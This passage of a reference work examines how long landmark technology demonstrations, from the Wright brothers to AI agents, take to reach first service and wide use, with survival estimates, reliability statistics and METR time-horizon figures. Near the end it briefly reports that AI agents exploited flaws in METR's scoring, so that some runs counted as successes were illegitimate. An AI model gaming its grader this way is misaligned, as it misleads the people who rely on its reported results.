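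A proof like this is a finished research result, but it may be far from practical use. The best earlier method needed about *n*^2.37 steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent by 0.12 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about three (10,000^0.12) if everything else is equal, which it usually isn't. The earlier record-setting methods required so much extra work that they would be faster only on matrices too large for any computer, so engineers never used them.

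These results are also little evidence of how ordinary mathematicians work, since several came from models that the companies had not released. Two weeks after the contest, Google gave subscribers a faster but weaker version of its olympiad system, which scored at the level of a bronze medal. Disclosures in papers are a better measure of everyday use. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that by late November, 16 months after the olympiad, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, which is well past a tenth. However, a contribution can be anything from a literature search to the main idea, and many mathematicians were using chatbots before July 2025, so the olympiad result cannot explain all of this use.

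Some mathematicians also dispute that solving famous problems is the right test. Tao and colleagues (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the real goal is understanding and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. A proof that nobody understands settles whether a statement is true but gives other mathematicians less to build on.

### Was it the technology, or the people who had to approve it?

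Photo search and mathematical proofs did not need a regulator's approval. A wrong photo wastes a second of the user's time, and a proof checker can confirm a proof without anyone having to trust the person or program that wrote it. In radiology, by contrast, American rules give hospitals little reason to let software work alone. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading, so the software adds to costs without saving a salary. Mousa adds that insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that a program makes by itself.

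Regulatory approval and Medicare payments brought an earlier generation of software into wide use within about twelve years, despite disappointing results. In 1998, American regulators approved programs that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and in 2001 Medicare began paying about $7 extra per scan for their use. By 2010, doctors were using them on about 74% of these scans. Yet a comparison of 43 clinics found that those using the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

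In 2021, less than four years after CheXNet, a World Health Organization recommendation allowed tuberculosis screening programmes to use software instead of a human reader for chest X-rays of anyone aged 15 or over. This task is closely related to CheXNet's, and Rajpurkar and colleagues had hoped that their work would help places with too few radiologists. In many of these places, the X-rays would otherwise go unread. A laboratory test also follows a suspicious X-ray, so the software's false alarms do limited harm, although it can still miss a patient who is ill. This case is good evidence that rules and the supply of doctors, as well as accuracy, have kept radiologists in charge elsewhere.

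Limits in the technology contributed to the delays, as did institutional requirements. Regulators ask for more evidence from software that works alone because one fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. That demand is reasonable because accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital, and a more dependable program would meet it sooner. The two causes are even harder to separate for drugs, because the clinical trials that delay approval are also needed to find out whether a drug works.

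The technology was clearly the main obstacle to machine translation at first. No regulator blocked it, and the government spent about $20 million on research over ten years. But demand was also weak. ALPAC found that one government translation service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Even a much better program would have had to compete with cheap, plentiful human translators.

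In the 1990s the program behind Babel Fish still produced rough translations, but its users' alternative was no translation at all. CompuServe, an American online service, offered subscribers human correction of machine translations at ten times the price. Gaspari and Hutchins report that 85% of requests were for the uncorrected version. So some of the delay after 1966 came from waiting for the web, which brought together millions of people who wanted a rough translation immediately and would not have paid for a good one.

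## How do the cases compare when set side by side?

Of 24 landmark demonstrations since 1908, 19 have led to a first service, typically after about six years, but only ten have led to wide use. Machine translation entered service decades before it was widely used, and many of the other technologies had a similar delay. Most of the 24 demonstrations come from spaceflight, fusion, robotics and AI, so the first step toward a broader sample is to add six from other fields or earlier periods.

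### Six more demonstrations

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew in December 1903, but few people knew. Afraid of being copied, they stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for buyers. Wilbur first flew in public on 8 August 1908 near Le Mans in France, and Smithsonian magazine's *1908* reports that no sceptic was left by the end of that year. The US Army accepted its first aeroplane in 1909, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chronology*, but this was hardly regular use. *Faster Higher Farther* notes that for more than a year from March 1910 the army still had only that aeroplane and one active pilot. A better date for first service is January 1914, when an airline began scheduled flights between St. Petersburg and Tampa in Florida. The Public Purpose's *Intercity Air, Rail and Bus Ridership History (US)* (2001) puts the airlines' share of American intercity travel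 by air, bus and rail at 3% in 1945 and 14% in 1950, so they passed 10% in about 1948, or later if the market includes cars.

On 25 April 1954, Bell Laboratories showed reporters a silicon solar cell that ran a small model Ferris wheel. CleanTechnica's *Celebrating The 60th Anniversary Of The First Practical Solar Cell* quotes the next day's New York Times on "the beginning of a new era". But a one-watt cell cost $286, and one of its inventors, Daryl Chapin, calculated that enough cells to power an average house would cost $1.43 million. Perlin's *Saved By the Space Race* says the cells sold only for toys and transistor radios until the satellite Vanguard I carried them into orbit in March 1958. Its ordinary battery ran out within 19 days, while the solar-powered transmitter worked for six years. Solar power first supplied a tenth of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, according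 to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). That was 72 years after the demonstration, and most of the growth came late. Output rose more than tenfold between 2015 and 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026).

The surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, and the patient lived for 18 days. Surgeons around the world followed with about 100 heart transplants in 1968. Most of the patients died within months, from infection or because their immune systems attacked the new heart, and by the early 1970s nearly every hospital had stopped. A team at Stanford University continued, so first service dates from 1968. The operation revived in the 1980s with cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. American surgeons now transplant about 4,500 hearts a year, but heart disease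 kills nearly 700,000 Americans a year. Because donor hearts are scarce, the operation has reached fewer than a tenth of the people whom the headlines of 1967 led to hope for a cure.

In December 1968, the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave a 90-minute demonstration of a computer with a mouse, windows, linked documents and shared editing over a video link. He presented it as a tool for office workers. By the mid-1970s, a few outside organisations were paying to use his system over a network, and in 1981 Xerox began selling an office computer with a mouse and windows. The mouse and windows came into wide use around the early 1990s, when ordinary office computers began to run Microsoft Windows.

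The supersonic airliner Concorde first flew in March 1969. Forecasters at the time expected a market for about 350 of the aircraft by 1980. British Airways and Air France began passenger flights in January 1976, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, and the last passengers flew in 2003.

In August 2013, Mark Post of Maastricht University served a hamburger in London that his team had grown from cow cells at a cost of about €250,000. Post thought commercial sales were ten to twenty years away. A restaurant in Singapore began selling cultured chicken only seven years later, in December 2020, but cultured meat's share of the meat market is still close to zero.

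### The 24 cases

The table gives the year of each milestone, with the lag in years in brackets. Where a milestone has not happened, the bracketed number is the wait so far. "By" marks the latest possible date, so the true lag may be shorter. The last column shows whether the method transferred. "Not needed" means the demonstrated task was itself the useful one.

| Demonstration | Forecast at the time | First service | Wide use | Transfer |
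|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers' public flights, 1908 | practical flight, no date | 1914 (5) | about 1948 (40) | not needed |
| Georgetown-IBM translation, 1954 | important fields in 3–5 years | by 1964 (10) | about 2015 (60) | no |
| Bell solar cell, 1954 | rival to atomic power, no date | 1958 (4) | 2026 (72) | yes |
| Heart transplant, 1967 | cure for failing hearts, no date | 1968 (under 1) | not yet (59) | not needed |
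| Engelbart's computer, 1968 | tool for office workers, no date | mid-1970s (6) | early 1990s (23) | yes |
| Concorde, 1969 | 350 aircraft by 1980 | 1976 (7) | not yet (57) | partly |
| Apollo 11, 1969 | Moon base by 1976 | not yet (57) | not yet (57) | partly |
| IBM logo in atoms, 1990 | tiny devices by about 2000 | about 1991, in research (1) | not yet (36) | yes |
| Long automated drives, 1995 | driverless cars in 10–20 years | 2020 (25) | not yet (31) | yes |
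| Deep Blue, 1997 | drug design and finance, no date | not yet (29) | not yet (29) | no |
| JET fusion record, 1997 | commercial power around 2050 | not yet (29) | not yet (29) | no |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | most Lyft rides by 2021 | 2020 (13) | not yet (19) | not needed |
| Towel-folding robot, 2010 | household robots, no date | by 2026 (16) | not yet (16) | no |
| Watson, 2011 | medical products in 2 years | by 2017 (6) | not yet (15) | partly |
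| AlexNet, 2012 | machines that see and drive, no date | 2013 (1) | by 2017 (5) | yes |
| Cultured-meat burger, 2013 | on sale in 10–20 years | 2020 (7) | not yet (13) | not needed |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015 | disaster robots, no date | not yet (11) | not yet (11) | partly |
| Falcon 9 landing, 2015 | cheaper launches, no date | 2017 (1) | by 2020 (5) | not needed |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | climate and disease, no date | by 2023 (7) | not yet (10) | yes |
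| CheXNet, 2017 | better than radiologists by 2021–2026 | about 2019 (2) | by 2024 (7) | yes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | an early glimpse, no date | 2020 (under 1) | 2023 (3) | yes |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | a change in medicine, no date | 2021 (1) | 2022, in research (2) | partly |
| NIF fusion shot, 2022 | power plants in the 2030s | not yet (4) | not yet (4) | no |
| Olympiad gold-medal scores, 2025 | tools for mathematicians, no date | 2025 (under 1) | by 2026 (1) | yes |

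Some of the forecasts came a few years before or after the demonstration, and the one for the 1995 drives is a recollection from 2015. The list leaves out the Chicago reactor of 1942 because it was secret, the fusion result of 1958 because it was a mistake, and the poker and video-game programs because their later use is poorly documented.

Wide use followed in six of the nine cases marked "yes" for transfer and in four of the other 15. Transfer looks like a useful clue, but people mostly learn about it afterwards, and nobody could have marked AlphaGo "yes" in March 2016.

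### Counting the demonstrations that are still waiting

Five of the 24 demonstrations have not reached first service, and 14 have not reached wide use. The ten that did reach wide use took a median of six years, and 60% of them took ten years or less. Both figures are far too optimistic for the whole group because they leave out the other 14. Counting all 14 as failures would be too pessimistic, since the NIF shot has had only four years to reach wide use.

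Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier method, which *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* (Dudley, Wickham and Coombs, 2016) explains for cancer trials. The method includes each case until its record ends. The steps for first service are as follows.

1. Line up all 24 demonstrations as if they had happened on the same day.
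2. Find the fraction still waiting after the first stretch of time. Nine reached first service within four years, so 15 of 24, or 0.625, were still waiting.
3. Take out any case whose history ends there, without calling it a success or a failure. NIF's shot drops out after four years, which leaves 14.
4. Find the fraction of those 14 still waiting at the next date. Seven more had reached first service by year ten, so the fraction is 7 of 14, or 0.5.
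5. Multiply the fractions. 0.625 × 0.5 is about 0.31, so an estimated 31% are still waiting after ten years and 69% have reached first service.

The full method repeats this each time a case reaches the milestone. The median lag is the point at which the fraction still waiting falls to half.

The first row of the next table gives the results for all 24 cases, and the other rows show how those results change with different choices. All figures are this reference's own calculations.

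| Way of counting | First service within 5, 10 and 20 years | Median lag to first service | Wide use within 5, 10 and 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 cases | 38%, 69%, 79% | 6 years | 21%, 26%, 26% |
| Fusion once, from 1997 | 39%, 70%, 80% | 6 years | 22%, 26%, 26% |
| Driving once, from 1995 | 39%, 72%, 78% | 6 years | 22%, 27%, 27% |
| Deep learning once, from 2012 | 26%, 60%, 74% | 7 years | 11%, 11%, 11% |
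| First service only in the market forecast | 29%, 56%, 67% | 7 years | no change |
| Wide use only for the boldest forecast | no change | no change | 13%, 13%, 13% |

The median time to wide use is more than 23 years. The method gives an estimate of about 60 years, but only two cases remain by then, and one of them determines the result. Dudley and colleagues repeat the advice to stop reading this kind of curve in a small study once fewer than ten cases remain. For first service, the number of cases drops below ten after about seven years. The median falls before that point, but the twenty-year figure falls after it and is rough.

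### How much the figures depend on the choices

Treating the fusion demonstrations or the driving demonstrations as a single case makes almost no difference. Doing the same for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, matters much more. Six of the 24 demonstrations used it: AlexNet, AlphaGo, CheXNet, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and the olympiad systems. These six are not independent, because each later team built on methods, hardware and confidence that the earlier ones had helped create. Counting only AlexNet from the six lowers the share reaching wide use within ten years from 26% to 11%.

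The choice of market matters about as much. The solar cell first entered service in satellites, the single atoms in physics laboratories and AlphaGo in sorting routines, none of which were the markets people had forecast. If those uses don't count, the share of cases with first service within ten years falls from 69% to 56%. In the last row, wide use requires AlexNet to have produced driverless cars, CheXNet to have replaced radiologists and AlphaFold to have changed medicine. None of them has, so the share in wide use within ten years halves.

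The measured lag also depends on which starting date is chosen. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Counted from then, the first driverless taxi service took 33 years to arrive instead of 25. Counting from 1903 would double the Wright brothers' lag to first service.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes early and late cases have the same prospects, and these don't. None of the 11 technologies demonstrated before 2000 reached wide use within 20 years, while six of the 12 demonstrated since 2010 did so within seven. The 26% therefore averages two very different groups, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that a new demonstration will lead to wide use within ten years.

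The difference also doesn't prove that technology now spreads faster. Five of the six quick cases are AI software that ran on computers and phones people already had, and some of them are in the table because they spread quickly and contrasted well with the slow ones. A different author could have picked six AI demonstrations from the same years that led nowhere. The change in first service is much smaller, with seven of the 12 demonstrations before 2010 reaching it within ten years, compared with nine of the 12 since.

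Two dozen hand-picked cases can still disprove a general rule. Concorde is a counterexample to the idea that a famous success leads to wide use within a decade, and GPT-3 to the idea that wide use always takes decades. Nine of the 19 demonstrations that led to first service have not led to wide use, so a forecast of first service is little help in predicting wide use. Because the cases are famous ones, they can't show what share of all demonstrations succeed or whether demonstrated technologies do better than others. The two to four decades that larger studies found for successful technologies remain a better starting point for forecasting wide use than any percentage in the table.

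### Forecasts against outcomes

Eleven of the 24 demonstrations came with a dated forecast, and nine of those can already be judged. Seven were too optimistic: those for translation, Concorde, the Moon base, devices built from atoms, the 1995 drives, driverless taxis and X-rays. IBM's forecast for Watson's first medical products was about right, though few hospitals used them. Post was too pessimistic about cultured meat, at least for its first sale.

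Pessimists were wrong more often about whether a machine would succeed than about its use, as some were about Go and NIF's laser. Pessimistic errors about use are probably undercounted, because people who expect nothing to happen soon seldom publish a date. Thirteen of the 24 forecasts had no date, including those for five of the six technologies that spread fastest.

Larger collections of forecasts show similar results. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Business computers and direct satellite broadcasts scored highest, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining scored lowest.

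Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. He recommended looking for trends that have lasted, especially falling costs. This advice would have helped with the Bell solar cell, whose high price was publicly known within two years.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they probably meant that they expected that share to come true, in which case he considers them extremely overconfident. He also points out that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to say how difficult the task was. Every item on the list predicted that something would happen by 2000, so the scoring could reveal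 excessive optimism but not excessive caution.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

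On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He also tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

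By mid-2026, Brooks had judged all his predictions dated before 2030 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which left 19 open. He had predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

Most of his predictions are that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a prediction also counts as correct if the thing never happens, so cautious predictions score better. His predictions that something will happen by a certain year are a harder test, and some of them failed. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business has not flown since June 2024, and the other announced a two-year pause in January.

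Brooks has also been too pessimistic. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks does not fully concede the point, because Waymo's remote staff sometimes help its cars and the cars do not always stop where he asks, but the service still meets the definition of first service. He made no prediction about the Falcon 9 rocket, but was surprised by its growth of 38% a year in launches over eight years.

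Brooks argues that people wrongly assume research, publicity, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. He thinks even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and gives the example of the operating system Unix and its free successor Linux. The five AI programs that came into wide use within seven years don't fit this rule. But Brooks is describing businesses that have to rebuild their operations around new software, whereas searching for a photo or asking a chatbot a question requires almost no such change.

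## Why is one success so far from dependable service?

Part of the delay between a demonstration and regular use comes from making the system reliable. A laundry robot may have to work only once in a demonstration, but in regular use it has to fold thousands of towels. A single success gives almost no information about how often later attempts will fail.

### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a system fails each attempt with the same probability *p*, and that one attempt does not affect the next. Its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

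*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one success and no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on a machine's failure rate is 95%, because a machine that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a 5% chance of working on its first attempt. For a long run of *n* successes without a failure, the limit is close to 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

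| Successes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | does not apply |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The Berkeley robot folded 50 towels out of 50, but that result was compatible with any failure rate from zero to almost 6%. The robots that folded 200,000 towels for paying clients had a worse record, with 99% passing inspection, but they provided much stronger evidence because, with so many towels, their failure rate could be estimated closely, at about 1%.

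The upper limit is not a best guess, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when people base later decisions on them. They recommend starting with what is already known, such as the failure rates of similar systems, and then adding the new results. Assumptions meant to be neutral don't solve the problem, because they give different estimates. After one success, two common ones give expected failure rates of a third and a quarter, and after a long perfect run their estimates differ by a factor of two.

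### Choosing the best attempt

These calculations assume that the audience sees every attempt. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries (1 − 0.95^50) and a better than even chance in 14. If its makers film all the attempts and publish only the best one, the video will look the same as a video of a reliable system.

A success tells us almost nothing about a system's reliability when its makers can choose which of many attempts to show. On a single attempt announced in advance, a system that works 99% of the time is about 20 times as likely to succeed as one that works 5% of the time. If the makers can show the best of 50 attempts, the more reliable system is only about 1.08 times as likely to produce a success.

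Tesla published a video in October 2016 of a car driving itself to the company's offices. According to the opening caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. He also said that a test car had hit a fence while engineers were trying to show that it could park itself. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023.

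For a December 2023 video of its Gemini model, Google's staff gave the model typed prompts and still images from footage of a person talking, drawing and moving objects. The edited video made the model seem to respond to the person at once. A note with the video said that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but viewers learned about the still images and typed prompts only when journalists asked.

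Repeated attempts are less likely to produce a success if the system either can do a task or can't. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined AI systems that had tried the same software task several times. All the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. But makers can choose which task to show as well as which attempt. If a system always succeeds at 5% of tasks and always fails at the rest, repeating one task 50 times doesn't improve the chance of success, but there is again a 92% chance of at least one success if the makers try 50 different tasks. The linguists behind the 1954 translation demonstration had this kind of freedom when they picked their sentences.

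### Why safe driving takes 275 million miles to prove

The rarer a failure is, the more attempts it takes to show that it is rare enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. The chance of driving one mile without a death was therefore 0.9999999891. Treating each mile as an attempt, they solved the same equation for *n*:

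*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

To show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths if the rate was the same as for human drivers. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

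Waymo's driverless cars have now driven about 270 million miles, nearly all of them since the service opened to the public, so the company had to begin service without this kind of proof. Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet could pass the same test with just under 4 million injury-free miles.

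Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car before it is driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objected that nobody would build such a car without "abundant precautions" and that the miles should add to the confidence those precautions already justify. Winkler and colleagues made the same argument for medicine. Counting that earlier confidence can greatly reduce the required distance, but only if people agree on how much confidence the design deserves, and outsiders watching a demonstration usually know little about the design.

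### How METR measures AI agents

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a measure that connects reliability with difficulty for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

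METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent about six times on every task and fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. The second figure is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks in the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

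METR then added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

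The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### From half the time to 99% of the time

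Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of all tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

An agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time, because it has to get through both days. By the same reasoning, the longest task it would complete 99% of the time has length *t* = *T*₅₀ × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so the horizon has to double 6.1 times before the agent can complete tasks of the original length 99% of the time.

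The table applies the model to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the length of the working week Faisal reports. The last two columns show how long the stricter horizon would take to reach 40 hours if the doubling continued.

| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings behind | Delay, doubling every 4 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
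| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model predicts 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's measurement as 25. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that METR gave no 80% figure for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed roughly constant as AI models have improved.

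Ord has since revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepting Gus Hamilton's finding that agents' risk of failure falls as a task continues. Hamilton's version raises *t*/*T*₅₀ to a power *k*, which is about 0.6 for most agents and 1 in the original model. With *k* = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is closer to the measurement than the original model's prediction for GPT-5 (21 minutes) but further from it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (9 minutes).

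The revision makes a large difference at 99%. With *k* = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of one working week has a 99% horizon of two minutes. The delay grows to about 41 months with four-month doubling, or 71 with seven-month doubling. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. He concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

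Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require many more tasks. By the rule of three, an agent must succeed about 300 times in a row to show a failure rate below 1%, and METR's earlier test had only 228 tasks of all lengths. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The falling risk of failure may come partly from mixing easy and hard tasks. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes could get dependable work from it even if its average success rate is only 50%. Matching human workers also requires less than a 99% success rate. The professionals in METR's original study succeeded at about half of 90-minute tasks, although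 they did better than the agents on very long ones.

Agents do worse at real work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's own agents completed research tasks without help. In October, the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with a working week in METR's tests.

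The difference is larger at stricter standards. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's chart, with OpenAI's data. He found it 133 times too long, which puts the real figure at about 12 minutes. His comparison mixes different models, and the ratio fell to 33 when he matched them. Some of the research tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a forecaster who took METR's horizon as the length of office job an agent can do reliably would be much too optimistic.

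### When a low success rate is enough

High reliability matters much less when failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. A system that solves a problem 5% of the time needs 20 independent attempts on average to solve it. If a computer can check the answers, as it can for formal mathematical proofs, the failed attempts waste only computing time. Selecting one success from many attempts makes a demonstration video misleading, but here it is a practical way to work.

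Programmers can often use unreliable agents for the same reason. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time at a task that takes a programmer three hours. The programmer spends ten minutes checking the result and does the task by hand if it is wrong. The programmer's average time per task is then 10 + 0.54 × 180, or about 107 minutes, a saving of 40%. Delegating saves time as long as checking takes less than 83 minutes. This leaves out the cost of running the agent. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

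Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Using an agent for the same three-hour task would save time only if checking its work took less than 142 minutes for monitoring or 45 minutes for writing the code.

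A driverless taxi cannot undo a mistake by trying again, because its passengers and the people around it suffer the consequences of the first attempt. A badly folded towel can go back in the pile, so a laundry can make money with a robot that fails far more often than would be acceptable for a taxi.

Checking is also harder for work that requires judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running the models 50 times would only have given the staff more designs to review.

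Automatic checks can fail too. Metavert reports that METR reviewed tasks of more than eight hours in its earlier test and found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring. An employer who relied only on the automatic score would have accepted that work.

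## Which features separate demonstrations that spread from those that stalled?

A technology can work reliably and still not spread, because nobody sells it or buyers already have something cheaper. In the 1970s the US Department of Commerce hired the RAND Corporation to find out why companies and cities adopted some technologies after a government demonstration and ignored others.

### What RAND found in 24 projects

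Baer and colleagues studied 24 projects in which federal agencies helped pay to demonstrate a technology for commercial use. The projects included two nuclear power stations, a nuclear-powered merchant ship and a computer program that read electrocardiograms. The sample has no purely private demonstrations for comparison.

A task force reported in the US Department of Energy's *Demonstration Project as a Procedure for Accelerating the Application of New Technology* (1978) that seven of the 24 demonstrations spread significantly. Success meant adoption away from the original site, as it did in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1978 study, which reused the RAND cases. A machine could therefore work well at the demonstration site and still count as a failure.

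RAND's clearest finding was that projects with high technical uncertainty led to little or no adoption elsewhere. With one exception, the other projects spread at least somewhat unless they met "institutional problems", such as having no company to sell the product. RAND's researchers rated uncertainty high if nobody had tested a prototype, or if the technology had basic problems that nobody knew how to solve. They rated it medium if engineers had tested the technology only on a smaller scale or were combining its parts in a new way, and low if the parts and their arrangement were both familiar.

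That proviso weakens the second half of the finding, since an institutional problem is easy to find once a project has failed. The Office of Technology Assessment study also suggests that selection explains part of the pattern. When engineers understand a technology well, its sponsors can tell whether it beats what people already use, and they don't demonstrate it if it doesn't. Forecasters can still use the pattern, whatever its cause.

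Strict deadlines were an even worse sign. None of the projects that had them spread at all, and none produced the information a buyer would have needed. Only one stayed in use at its own site. Most of these deadlines were political and had little to do with getting others to adopt the technology.

Projects that received more than 90% of their money from the federal government also had a poor chance of spreading, while all seven successes had other contributors. A city or company that spends its own money probably expects to use the result. Another reason public money was not enough is that research is only a small part of the cost of bringing a technology to market, according to Arthur D. Little's *Federal Funding of Civilian Research and Development* (1976).

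Baer and colleagues found that getting information to potential users was not a serious problem. If so, lack of publicity is not why some projects stalled, and the fame of a landmark demonstration may do little to help its technology spread.

### A desalination plant, a transit system and a refuse truck

The one exception among the projects with medium or low uncertainty was the desalination plant at Freeport, Texas, where interruptions had discouraged buyers. Engineers had tried its process, which evaporates seawater in long vertical tubes, only in a pilot plant. The energy task force concluded that political pressure had made the project start too early. The Office of Technology Assessment study recommends finishing development at a test site first, where a breakdown does less damage to the technology's reputation.

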